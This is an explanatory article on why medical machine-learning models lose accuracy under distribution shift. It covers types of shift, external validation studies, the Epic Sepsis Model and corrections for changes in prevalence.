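# Why machine-learning models in medicine fail on inputs slightly different from their training data

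## What does it mean for a medical model to meet unfamiliar data?

A clinical prediction model is a program that uses recorded facts about a patient, such as age, laboratory results or a scan, to estimate something the doctor does not yet know, such as whether a tumour is malignant or whether the patient will die within a month. Some models are short formulas with a dozen inputs, and others are neural networks that process every pixel of an image. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives as examples QRISK for the risk of cardiovascular disease, PREDICT for survival after breast cancer, and ARDA for diabetic eye disease.

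Developers build a medical model from the records of particular hospitals over particular years, and it often does worse at another hospital, or at the same hospital a few years later. *Distribution shift* is the statistical term for any difference between a model's training data and the data it later receives. The "distribution" is the proportions in which different kinds of patients, measurements and outcomes occur.

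### How developers fit and test a model

A model starts as a formula with adjustable numbers. Developers collect examples, meaning patients for whom they have both the inputs and the outcome, and a computer adjusts the numbers step by step to make the model's average error across all the examples as small as it can. This ordinary kind of training is called *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM). It does not distinguish signs of disease from other features that predict the outcome. For example, if staff use a portable X-ray machine for patients too ill to leave their beds, the look of a portable film may predict death about as well as a shadow on the lung does, and the model will learn to use both. Researchers call a feature like the look of the film a *shortcut*.

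A flexible model can also overfit, meaning that it memorises quirks of its training examples that new patients won't share. To detect this, developers set some patients' data aside. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) describes the usual split into a training set for fitting the model's parameters, a validation set for monitoring progress, and a test set that nobody uses until training is over.

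Testing a model on a random sample of patients from the same source as its training data is called *internal validation*. It gives a fair estimate of the model's performance on similar patients but doesn't guarantee the same performance elsewhere. The test patients passed through the same wards and machines as the training patients, so if the model relies on the look of portable films, that also raises its test score. Only *external validation*, which uses patients from another place or time, can expose this problem.

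Even the score on internal test data can be too high. Castro and colleagues point out that developers who repeatedly use the same test set gradually let information from it leak into the model. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, describe a more basic leak in CheXNet, a well-known network for chest X-rays. CheXNet's developers first split their data by image rather than by patient, so X-rays of the same person could appear in both the training and test sets. They corrected this, but the network still failed to carry over to other hospitals. A hospital also cannot simply recompute the score once the model is running, because it does not yet have confirmed answers for new patients.

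### The kinds of shift

X stands for everything the model receives about a patient, and Y for the outcome, here whether the patient has the disease. P(X) describes how common each kind of patient record is, and P(Y) how common the disease is. A prediction model estimates P(Y|X), read "the probability of Y given X", which is the share of patients with a certain record who have the disease.

In a *covariate shift*, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not. Butler and colleagues give the example of a model trained on younger patients and then used on an older population. A 75-year-old with given readings has the same risk as before, but the clinic sees more 75-year-olds. The learned relation still holds in principle, but Castro and colleagues warn that good predictions are not guaranteed for kinds of patient missing from the training data. A model too simple to capture the true relation may also predict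 poorly.

In a *label shift*, also called prevalence shift, the disease becomes rarer or more common, so P(Y) changes, but sick and healthy people each look the same as before, so P(X|Y) does not. This changes the risk of disease given a finding. For example, suppose a finding is present in 80% of patients with a disease and 10% of those without. At a specialist clinic where 200 of every 1,000 patients have the disease, 160 of them show the finding, and so do 80 of the 800 others, so the risk given the finding is 160 in 240, or 67%. In a practice where 20 in 1,000 have the disease, 16 of them and 98 of the others show the finding, so the risk is 16 in 114, or 14%, but a model fitted at the clinic would still give 67%.

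*Concept shift* is a change in P(Y|X) for reasons other than prevalence. Butler and colleagues give the example of new treatment protocols, which change the outlook for patients who look the same on admission. A predicted risk is always the risk under the care hospitals were giving when the data were collected. Lasko and colleagues retell a case from pneumonia research. In one set of hospital records, pneumonia patients with asthma survived more often than the rest because doctors were likely to send them straight to intensive care. Without that practice, their risk would no longer be low. The definition of Y can also change. When the criteria for sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection) changed from Sepsis-2 to Sepsis-3, the emphasis moved from signs of inflammation to signs of organ failure, and a different group of patients received the label.

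An *acquisition shift* occurs when a change in how data are collected produces different data for the same patient. Castro and colleagues imagine a model that outlines brain tumours, trained on scans from a high-resolution 3-tesla research scanner and then used in clinics with conventional 1.5-tesla machines. They define the shift as a change in P(X|Z), the distribution of images X given the real anatomy Z, which nobody observes directly. Scanners are the best-known source, but Butler and colleagues also mention body mass index, which one clinic measures and another takes from the patient's own report, and the Glasgow coma scale, a consciousness score that can vary with who assigns it.

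Authors disagree on how to classify acquisition shift. The survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) classifies it as covariate shift, since the image changes. Butler and colleagues treat new imaging equipment as a change in P(X|Y). The survey's label is awkward because covariate shift by definition leaves P(Y|X) unchanged, and the same shade of grey may not mean the same thing on a new scanner as on the old one.

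Identifying the type of shift matters because different types need different remedies. Butler and colleagues describe an invented sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. Investigators see that the inputs have a different distribution and try importance weighting, which gives more weight to training patients who resemble the new hospital's. This barely helps, because the two hospitals use different monitors and the measurements themselves needed correcting. According to *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024), correcting for prevalence when the images are what changed may even drastically worsen the predicted risks.

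Butler and colleagues hold that joint shifts, in which several of these quantities change at once, are "more common than not in healthcare". In the brain-tumour example, the research patients were also mostly older, which changes both how the brain looks and the mix of tumours. *Prolonged Length of Stay After Lung Resection* tested a surgical model at an outside hospital and found large differences in the mix of operations and in the summaries of blood pressure, which the two sources had also processed differently. The study could not determine how much of the lost accuracy each difference had caused. In *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders*, reweighting patients to undo the covariate shift between hospitals brought little benefit. This would be expected if P(Y|X) differed as well, though reweighting can also fail for technical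 reasons.

### Ranking, risk and the alert

A model can do worse in several ways, including in its discrimination and its calibration. *Discrimination* is how well it ranks patients by risk. It is usually measured by the AUROC, or c-statistic, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. *Calibration* is how well the predicted risks match what happens, so that of 100 patients given a 10% risk, about 10 have the event. A model can have one without the other. For example, halving every risk predicted by a well-calibrated model would leave the AUROC unchanged, because the patients would stay in the same order, but the model would then underestimate their risks by half.

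Many models flag a patient when their score exceeds a set value, called the *alert threshold*. A threshold that catches most deaths with few false alarms at one hospital may do neither at another, because patients' scores there cluster around different values. *Multi-environment evaluation and decision-level analysis of clinical prediction models under dataset shift* tested models that predict death in intensive care by moving them between two databases, MIMIC and eICU, without changing the threshold. One model, trained on eICU and used on MIMIC, flagged 18 of the 33 patients who died and 33 of the 77 who survived. A model of the same type, trained on MIMIC and used on eICU, flagged 44 of the 117 patients who died and raised 422 false alarms. The samples are small, and another model in the comparison was already failing at its threshold on data from the database it was trained on, so a bad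 result after a move isn't always caused by the move.

### How the hospital gets into the record

Lasko and colleagues use a causal diagram to explain where the differences come from. At its centre is a chain, C → Z → E, in which causes (C) lead to a disease process (Z), which leads to effects (E). In a heart attack, Z is the sudden death of heart muscle. C runs from a blocked artery back to diet and genes, and E includes chest pain and the release of enzymes into the blood. The links nearest the disease process work the same way everywhere, so a blocked artery kills heart muscle in any city. But diet, exercise and medication vary with place and time, and the number of heart attacks varies with them.

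Nobody records C, Z or E directly. For example, doctors cannot ordinarily see heart muscle die. The record instead contains a set of observations, O, such as test results, images, billing codes and notes. The diagram also includes the site, T, which means a place at a certain time, and a set of decisions, S, about which observations to make and when. Arrows run from the site to the causes, the observations and the decisions, so the hospital affects the data through all three.

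Data can be unfamiliar to a model because a hospital uses different instruments or codes. Lasko and colleagues note that two hospitals may use different codes from the same standard catalogue for equivalent laboratory tests. *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model*, a study of a model for kidney injury, found that all six hospitals coded the injectable antibiotic vancomycin differently, and only the training hospital's coding seemed to produce a signal strong enough for the model to detect.

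Decisions about which tests to order also shape the data, though less obviously. Clinicians often order a measurement because they suspect its value is abnormal, so recorded values differ systematically from those nobody measured. This is called *informative missingness*. Statisticians distinguish data missing completely at random, as when a tube breaks, from data missing at random, where the gap depends only on other things in the record, and data missing not at random, where the gap depends on the unseen value itself, which is common in clinical records.

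The effect can be large even when no measured value differs. For example, two hospitals might each have 50 sepsis cases per 1,000 patients. The first orders a certain blood test for 80% of the patients who will turn out to have sepsis (40 patients) and 10% of the others (95 patients), so a patient with a result on file has a 40 in 135 chance of sepsis, or about 30%. The second hospital tests everyone at admission, so a patient with a result on file has a 5% chance. A model trained at the first hospital would score every patient at the second as a suspected case.

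How patients are selected for the training data also determines what kind of shift results. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) simulates a model that estimates tumour volume from CT images, whose appearance depends on both the tumour and the dose of contrast agent. If patients are selected by how their images look, P(Y|X), the distribution of tumour volume given the image, does not change, and the learned relation remains valid. If patients with a low dose tend to drop out, the relation between image and volume in the training data can change, because the dose affects how the image looks.

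The diagram shows why it matters what a model "conditions on", or takes as given. If a model could condition on the true causes and effects, knowing the site would not improve its predictions, because P(Y|C,E) is the same at every hospital. Actual models estimate P(Y|O), and the observation O depends on both the patient's state and the hospital's way of observing. A high reading may come from a sick patient or from a machine that reads high, so learning which machine was used changes what one should believe about the patient. The best prediction from O therefore depends on T, and a powerful enough model will infer T from clues such as the weekday of a test or the texture of an X-ray. Lasko and colleagues do not call this cheating, and radiologists also want to know who ordered an X-ray and why.

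Lasko and colleagues argue for this view without measuring it, and they say they know of no experiment that weighs these inherent differences against plain errors such as overfitting. The 2023 preprint of their article does describe a suggestive case, a system by de Fauw and colleagues for deciding on referrals from retinal scans. The system made errors in 5.5% of cases on its internal test and 46% on scans from a different type of machine. One part of it turned the scan into a map of tissue layers, and another read the map. Retraining only the first part on the new machine's scans brought the error down to 3%. The relation between tissue and disease had stayed the same, but the new machine produced different images of the tissue.

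### The problem since 1961

The difficulty is as old as computer diagnosis. In 1961 Warner, Toronto and colleagues, in *A Mathematical Approach to Medical Diagnosis*, published a program for congenital heart disease. It held a table of how often each of 50 findings occurs in each of 33 diagnoses, which they compiled from the literature, from 1,035 patients referred to their laboratory and, for rare defects, from estimates. For each diagnosis y and findings x₁, x₂ and so on, the program applied Bayes' rule:

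P(y|x₁, x₂, …) = P(y) · P(x₁|y) · P(x₂|y) · … / (the same product summed over all diagnoses)

On the first 36 cases, the program's top diagnosis was right at least as often as that of three experienced cardiologists. Warner and colleagues recognized that another laboratory might have different disease rates and patient ages, but they wrote that the remaining figures "should remain constant from one laboratory to the next". In today's terms, they expected only label shift and a change in the age mix.

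According to Lasko and colleagues, the model failed on outside data. Bruce and Yarnall tried the approach with data from three sites in 1966 and had the same failure, which they attributed to differences in the figures that were supposed to stay constant. In *An Analysis of Diagnostic Reasoning*, Feinstein (1974) wrote that the purely statistical approach had "two insurmountable handicaps", since it skipped the intermediate decisions a doctor makes between raw findings and a diagnosis. Lasko and colleagues report that he had also objected that the accuracy of observations, the prevalence of disease and even the definitions of findings varied from place to place.

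In *Geographical variation in disease presentation*, de Dombal, Staniland and Clamp (1981) drew on international studies of 6,000 patients with acute abdominal pain, 1,500 with inflammatory bowel disease and 1,300 with bleeding from the upper gut. Both the frequency of each disease and the frequency of symptoms within a disease varied so much by region that they considered the variation a considerable threat to any automated system. They called for large multinational collections of cases with definitions agreed in advance. There was some evidence for this approach, since probabilities pooled from all the hospitals worked much better at each contributing hospital than probabilities borrowed from another one, though not quite as well as the hospital's own.

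## How much accuracy do medical models lose in a new hospital?

De Dombal's group had measured how much diseases and symptoms vary between regions. Later reviewers measured how much performance models lose because of this variation, by collecting studies that reported both internal and external validation. In radiology, *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) covers 83 such studies from 2015 to early 2021, with 86 deep-learning algorithms. Seventy of the 86 (81%) did worse in external validation. On a scale from 0 to 1, performance fell by at least 0.05 for 42 of the 86 (49%) and by at least 0.10 for 21 (24%).

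The finding that 81% of algorithms scored lower on outside data is less alarming than it sounds, because it includes falls of any size. Even if the outside patients were no harder than the internal ones, chance alone would give about half of the algorithms a lower score the second time. The 24% with large falls are more worrying, though outside test sets were typically smaller, so some of those falls will be noise too. Yu and colleagues also warn that when an algorithm does better on outside data, the cause may be leaked information or an unrepresentative test set. They found no association between the size of the loss and any of the study characteristics they examined.

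Another review, *Radiology artificial intelligence* (2022), could compare internal and external results in 77 studies. Performance fell by 6% on average. The drop was 10% or less in 60 of the 77 studies, but the change ranged from a 4% gain to a 44% loss.

Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, searched for studies from January 2022 to June 2025 and included only six. Of the 318 abstracts they screened, they rejected 211 because the study had no external validation. The median fall in AUROC among the six was only about 0.03, but a small fall in AUROC can accompany a large change in alerts. When one network for detecting neck fractures was tested on an older group of trauma patients, its sensitivity (the share of real cases it flags) was almost unchanged, at 86% against 85%. Its specificity (the share of unaffected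 patients it correctly leaves alone) fell from 94% to 70%, which means 30 false alarms per 100 patients without a fracture instead of 6. The study had only 50 patients with a fracture and 50 without, so the exact figure is uncertain.

Results outside radiology are just as uneven. In *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* (2026), the accuracy of one brain-scan model rose from 96.4% to 98.2% at an outside hospital, while the AUROC of a voice model fell from 0.98 to 0.78 on groups of speakers who were not in its training data. The balanced accuracy of a handwriting and movement model fell from about 82% to between 38% and 65% on a language left out of training.

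Averages can hide how much accuracy varies between hospitals. *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* (2026) gives a pooled sensitivity of 0.92 for 20 studies with internal validation only, and 0.90 for nine with external validation. These averages are close, but they come from different models, not the same ones tested twice. For a hospital about to install a model, the average matters less than the 95% prediction interval for the external studies, which is the range in which the result of one more such study should fall 95% of the time. That interval ran from 0.32 to 0.99.

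### One COVID-19 model in 24 cohorts

When different models are tested in different places, it is hard to tell whether a poor result comes from the model or the place, so it helps to test one model in many places. *Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19* did this for eight models, using the records of 46,914 hospital patients in 18 countries. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) highlights the results for one of them, the Wang clinical model, which predicts death in hospital. Its test covered 24 cohorts from 16 countries, with 25 to 25,056 patients per cohort and mean ages from 45 to 71.

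The pooled c-statistic was 0.77, with a prediction interval from 0.63 to 0.87, so the model could rank patients rather poorly or very well at the next hospital to try it.

The predicted risks were less reliable than the ranking. The ratio of observed to expected deaths was 0.65 overall, so 65 patients died for every 100 deaths the model predicted. The prediction interval for this ratio ran from 0.23 to 1.89, which means the model could predict anywhere from more than four times as many deaths as occur to just over half as many.

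The researchers also estimated the calibration slope, which measures whether the predicted risks are spread out by the right amount. A slope of 1 is correct, and a slope below 1 means that the model's high risks are too high and its low risks too low. The Wang model had a pooled slope of 0.50. The slope applies to the logarithm of the odds, so if the model predicts that one patient's odds of dying are nine times another's, the real ratio is about three, the square root of nine. The prediction interval, 0.34 to 0.66, is well below 1, so the model will probably exaggerate differences in risk at any new hospital.

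Other COVID-19 scores did much better. Researchers in Britain followed two of them, for death and for deterioration, in 76,588 patients at 306 hospitals, and published the results as *Prospective validation of the 4C prognostic models for adults hospitalised with COVID-19*. The mortality score had a c-statistic of 0.78, close to its original result, with similar values in all nine National Health Service regions and a calibration slope of 1.09. That was a test across one country, during a later wave of the pandemic. In *External validation of the 4C mortality score among COVID-19 patients*, the same score crossed the Atlantic to hospitals in southern Ontario and had an AUROC of 0.77 among 959 patients. (The confidence interval printed beside it, 0.79 to 0.87, does not contain 0.77, so one of these numbers must be wrong. The results for the three waves were 0.81, 0.74 and 0.76.)

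Older formulas have done worse on clinical-trial data. Van Calster and colleagues cite 104 cardiovascular models whose median c-statistic fell from 0.76 to 0.64, partly because trial patients are more alike.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, an American company with about 41% of the inpatient market for electronic record software, trains prediction models on data from a small number of hospitals and offers them to its customers. In 2018 it released a model that warns of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals used it. Version 1 was a penalised logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a risk. The penalty keeps the weights small during fitting to limit overfitting.

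Epic's documentation gave its sepsis model an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, based on three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three independent studies with 922,754 patients and found an AUROC of 0.65 (confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). In one of these studies, at the University of Michigan, the model flagged only 33% of the patients who developed sepsis, and 12% of the patients it flagged had it.

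Another of the three studies covered nine hospitals in one network, where the AUROC ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72. About 12% of patients had sepsis at the two hospitals with the lowest values, compared with fewer than 5% at the two with the highest. The AUROC does not depend directly on prevalence, so the sepsis rate is probably a marker for something else, such as sicker and more complicated patients.

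Some of Epic's models lost less accuracy. For the Deterioration Index, which predicts death or an unplanned move to intensive care, Patel and colleagues found a pooled AUROC of 0.79, while Epic had reported 0.80. The AUROC of an index for end-of-life care fell from 0.89 to 0.76. It was 0.82 among adults aged 65 or older in one health system, but 0.73 and 0.71 in two groups of cancer patients.

Epic released version 2 of the sepsis model in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of those before it. Hospitals can also tune its parameters on data from their own past patients. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 by August 2025, and more than 100 organisations still had version 1.

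In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues tested version 2 of the model on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems, immediately after each had switched to it. The model gives every patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. To compare the four systems fairly, they found the score threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each one, then calculated the share of flagged patients who had sepsis (the positive predictive value).

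| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Although every system had tuned the model to its own patients, the right threshold still varied from 14 to 37. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed more than the intended 40% of cases, while the reverse swap would have given Emory's staff many more alarms. MetroHealth has the best ranking in the table but a lower positive predictive value than Oregon, because sepsis is less than a third as common at MetroHealth and false alarms outnumber the real cases even when their rate is low.

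Wong and colleagues think the model is better at finding sepsis that patients already have on arrival than sepsis that develops later in a long stay. The figures are consistent with this. At Emory and MetroHealth, 60% or more of the cases began in the emergency department, compared with fewer than 45% at the other two. But with only four health systems, many other differences could produce the same pattern.

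The table also leaves out some patients. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded anyone who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. This removed 10% of the sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. The number of patients the model can cover therefore depends on how quickly a hospital draws blood.

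### What made version 2 better?

Version 1 ran silently during the study, so both versions scored the same patients. Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four systems, and version 2 scored higher at every one. The comparison can't separate the effect of switching to trees from the effect of local tuning, because Epic changed the type of model, addressed earlier criticism of its inputs and outcome labels, and added local tuning in the same release. Wong and colleagues say they cannot judge version 2 without tuning, because all four systems tuned it before switching it on.

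Part of the gain could also come from the alerts, since only version 2's alerts reached the staff during the study. If an alert prompts a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, those orders help the patient count as a sepsis case, which makes the model appear to have been right. Wong and colleagues checked for this and found that the sepsis rate had not changed after the switch, so a large effect is less likely.

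In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the untuned version on 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals near Boston and found an AUROC of 0.86. That is within the range for the tuned versions, so tuning is probably not the whole explanation. But the hospitals and patients were different, and the study used the same outcome definition Epic had used to develop the model, which may have raised its AUROC. Isolating the effect of tuning would require testing the tuned and untuned models on the same patients.

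### How much of a measured loss is shift?

A drop between two test scores is evidence of distribution shift only if the tests were otherwise alike, and often they weren't. Tuttle and colleagues show how much the scoring method can matter. Their 0.86 comes from one score per hospitalisation, which is the highest in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and the highest of the whole stay for everyone else. This favours the model because patients without sepsis usually went home quickly and so had little time to produce a high score by chance. Their median stay was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis.

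The researchers then evaluated the same model on the same patients differently. At every hour of the stay, they took the highest score from the past two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. This change alone lowered the AUROC by 0.24, to 0.62, and raised the number of false alerts per true alert from 6 to 24. The drop in AUROC is larger than the gap between Epic's claims for version 1 and the pooled external result. Neither method is simply the right one, but they measure different things, so a loss calculated by comparing their results would be meaningless. Wong and colleagues also scored individual predictions, with a 12-hour window, and their range of 0.82 to 0.92 became 0.75 to 0.85.

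The outcome label can also change between tests. Lasko and colleagues attribute the fall in version 1's accuracy at least partly to a more careful definition of sepsis in the external study. Wong and colleagues list non-clinical outcome labels among the model's suspected faults. If the developer and the outside investigators counted different patients as septic, the model would lose accuracy even on the developer's own wards. This counts as shift if the new hospital itself diagnoses sepsis by different criteria, because the difference will then be present in daily use. If only the investigators use those criteria, the lower score comes from testing the model on a different outcome.

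Labels can also differ when everyone is trying to record the same thing. Van Calster and colleagues describe an exercise in which seven expert radiologists checked 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia and all agreed on 52. A network trained on one expert's labels and tested on another's would lose accuracy simply because the two experts disagreed. Van Calster and colleagues also cite a review of 27 studies of delirium models, in which staff assessed delirium in at least ten ways, from standard questionnaires to reading old charts, which made its apparent rate vary widely.

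Information leaks inflate a model's score during development, so a leak-free test elsewhere looks like a decline in accuracy. A leak is information in the training data that the model would not have when it is used. Lasko and colleagues give an example that fits sepsis well. Suppose a developer takes the records of septic patients from admission to onset, and the records of everyone else from admission to discharge. Signs that a patient is about to go home, such as coming off a ventilator, then appear only in the second group. The model learns to associate these signs with not having sepsis, and it will seem very accurate until someone uses it on patients who are still in the hospital.

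Version 1 of the Epic model had a related weakness, because its inputs included antibiotic orders. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so a high score after the order adds little. Doctors at other hospitals also order antibiotics before the formal criteria are met, so this kind of leak can inflate the model's measured accuracy there too. Wong and colleagues tested for it by counting only the scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a body-fluid culture or lactate (a blood test often used when sepsis is suspected). The AUROC of version 2 fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, while that of version 1 fell more.

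Overfitting is harder to recognise from outside. An overfitted model does worse on new patients than on its training patients, at any hospital. A clean internal test would already show this loss, and overfitting would cause no further drop at a new hospital. It looks like a failure to transfer between hospitals only when the internal test was contaminated or the developer reported the score on the training patients. Lasko and colleagues believe that a noticeable share of reported failures are of this kind.

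The errors of the Wang COVID-19 model may have two causes. Its calibration slope was expected to stay below 0.66 everywhere. A slope well below 1 usually indicates overfitting, which suggests that the model was flawed from the start. But its ratio of observed to expected deaths could be above or below 1 depending on the cohort. A flaw in the formula would not cause that variation by itself, so the places must also differ.

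Small test sets make it harder to measure how much accuracy a model loses in a new hospital. Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, tested three networks, trained at Duke University, on mammograms from Emory University and the software company iCAD. The AUROC for malignancy fell by 0.12 on average, which the researchers attribute to distribution shift and the small size of mammography datasets. However, the internal test had only 78 images from 49 women, and the confidence intervals for all sites overlap, so chance could explain much of the fall.

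The networks also classified the edge of each mass, and on this task the loss was too large to be due to chance. The main model's AUROC fell from 0.95 at Duke to 0.63 at Emory and 0.70 at iCAD. But a single radiologist had labelled the edges in the Duke training images, while the Emory labels came from routine examination records and iCAD recorded only whether an edge was spiculated (spiky). The networks may have learned that radiologist's habits as well as the appearance of tumours. Moffett and colleagues cannot check this because they do not have images labelled by both the Duke radiologist and the other sites.

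Selective reporting can distort the comparison in either direction. Van Calster and colleagues object to journals that require an external validation with every new model, because this encourages developers to report only the setting where the result was favourable. Models that fail elsewhere may also never be published, and both would make the losses in the reviews look too small. For a commercial model already in use, hospitals may be more likely to publish when they find that it performs badly, which would make the losses look too large. We have no direct evidence that this happened with version 1, but its pooled value of 0.65 is based on three papers, and nine of the eleven results come from one hospital network. Tuttle and colleagues cite external AUROCs for version 1 ranging from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83.

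These explanations address the gap between a developer's figure and an outsider's, but they explain much less of the variation among outside hospitals when one team applies the same formula, outcome definition and scoring method to each. Under those conditions, Version 1 had an AUROC of 0.65 at one of Wong and colleagues' four health systems and 0.84 at another, with samples large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. Something about the hospitals or their patients therefore matters a great deal, though it need not be the disease. Under the study's definition, a patient counts as a sepsis case only if a doctor orders a culture and gives antibiotics, so two hospitals with identical patients but different ordering habits would still have different cases for the model to find.

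## Which changes spoil the ranking of patients, and which spoil the predicted risks?

A model's ranking of patients and its predicted risks can fail separately. Van Calster and colleagues describe how EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, performed over 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start it predicted an average risk of 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By the end it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. Its c-statistic, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, showed no steady decline and stayed between 0.79 and 0.85.

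Other models keep their predicted risks roughly right but rank patients less accurately. Van Amsterdam (2025), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, gives a rule for which failure to expect, based on whether the model's inputs are causes or effects of the outcome.

### The direction of cause and effect

Measures of discrimination group patients by whether they are sick, while calibration groups them by predicted risk. Sensitivity uses only the sick patients and specificity only the healthy ones, and the AUROC combines the two over all thresholds. All three therefore depend on P(X|Y), the distribution of patient records among the sick and among the healthy, but not on how many patients are sick. Calibration compares predicted risks with how often patients given those risks are sick, so it depends on P(Y|X), the probability of disease given a patient's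 record.

Van Amsterdam then defines a change of case-mix as a change in how common the causes are, while how they produce their effects stays the same. The idea comes from the assumption in causal theory that how often a cause occurs is independent of what it does when it occurs. Diabetes is more common among patients at a diabetes clinic than at a general practice, but one may hope that it damages the arteries in the same way in both groups.

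In prognosis, the inputs are often causes of the outcome, as when a model predicts heart attacks from age and cholesterol. A new case-mix then changes P(X) but not P(Y|X). The predicted risks stay correct, but how well the model ranks patients can change a great deal. Suppose a model correctly gives every patient a risk of either 5% or 25%. In a practice with 500 patients of each kind, its AUROC is 0.70. In a clinic with 100 low-risk and 900 high-risk patients, it is 0.55, because both patients now have the same score in most of the pairs the model has to rank.

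In diagnosis, the inputs (X) are often effects of the disease (Y). For example, a heart attack causes chest pain and an abnormal electrocardiogram, and the model uses these to predict the heart attack. In such cases, a new case-mix changes P(Y) but not P(X|Y), which is called label shift. Sensitivity, specificity and the AUROC stay the same, but the predicted risks become wrong.

Sometimes neither variable causes the other. Van Amsterdam's example is predicting lung cancer from yellow fingers. Smoking causes both. If a region has fewer smokers, a larger share of its yellow fingers will have some harmless explanation, so P(Y|X) changes. More of its lung cancer patients will be non-smokers with clean fingers, so P(X|Y) changes too. In this case neither the ranking nor the predicted risks are reliable.

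### What the theorem requires

The result on calibration assumes that the model's predicted risk was correct in training for every distinct patient record. The usual calibration check tests only whether predictions are right on average among patients with the same score. It would find nothing wrong with a model that predicts 10% for two equally large groups whose true risks are 5% and 15%. But if a new clinic has three patients from the second group for every one from the first, 12.5% of them will have the event, and the model will look miscalibrated even though P(Y|X) hasn't changed.

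Every kind of patient at the new place must also occur in the training data, and the recorded inputs must relate to the outcome in the same way in both places. The second condition can fail if something the model doesn't include, such as frailty, differs between the two places.

The result on discrimination requires only that both sick and healthy patients occur in each place, and that each group look the same in both places. The model doesn't have to be well calibrated, or even perform well.

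Van Amsterdam illustrates both results with simulated patients in a screening programme, a general practice and a hospital. For prognosis, he draws each patient's true risk from a beta distribution (which produces values between 0 and 1) that differs between the three settings, and he gives the model an input that determines this risk exactly. For diagnosis, he gives each patient a single test value, which averages 0 in healthy people and 1 in sick people in all three settings. The figures in this table are calculated from his simulation parameters.

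| Setting | Prognosis: average risk | Prognosis: AUROC | Diagnosis: prevalence | Diagnosis: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 9% | 0.70 | 20% | 0.76 |
| General practice | 33% | 0.65 | 33% | 0.76 |
| Hospital | 33% | 0.61 | 50% | 0.76 |

The prognostic model's risks remain correct in all three settings, but the diagnostic model's do not. A test value of 0.5 is equally likely in sick and healthy people, so the true risk at that value equals the prevalence. A model trained on the screening patients would predict a 20% risk for hospital patients with that value, whose true risk is 50%.

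Van Amsterdam's prognosis parameters give the hospital and the general practice the same average risk, although he describes the hospital as the high-prevalence setting. The only difference is that hospital patients' risks lie closer together, which lowers the AUROC from 0.65 to 0.61. The ranking can also improve in a new setting if the patients there differ more from one another, but perfect calibration can only get worse.

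### Correcting for a change in prevalence

Label shift has an exact correction, which follows from Bayes' rule. It is simplest in odds, meaning the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease. If π is the prevalence at the training hospital, then for a patient with record x:

odds of disease given x = [P(x|sick) / P(x|healthy)] × [π / (1 − π)]

The first bracket is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how much more often this record occurs in sick people than in healthy ones. Label shift leaves it unchanged. Writing the same equation for a new hospital with prevalence π′ and dividing one by the other removes the likelihood ratio:

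new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

In the first section's example, the positive predictive value of a finding fell from 67% to 14% when prevalence fell from 20% to 2%, although the test was as good as before. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, the finding is eight times as common in sick patients as in healthy ones, so it multiplies the odds of disease by 8 at either prevalence. The odds rise from 0.25 to 2 when prevalence is 20%, and from 0.0204 to 0.163 when it is 2%.

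The correction works for any prediction and doesn't require the likelihood ratio. Between these two places, the multiplier is 0.0204 / 0.25, or about 0.082. A predicted risk of 30% corresponds to odds of 0.43, which become 0.035, so the corrected risk is about 3.4%. The same multiplier applies to every patient's odds, so the ranking does not change. But if staff keep an alert threshold of 30% on the uncorrected score, they will flag patients whose real risk is as low as about 3.4%.

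This correction only works if the disease became rarer in the way the formula assumes. Suppose the new clinic has fewer cases because its patients are younger, and age is one of the model's inputs. The model already gives younger patients lower risks, so the correction would lower their risks for age a second time, and a patient whose true risk is 30% would be told it is 3.4%. The number of cases falls in both situations, so a hospital cannot choose the right response from that number alone.

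### Does the pattern appear in real models?

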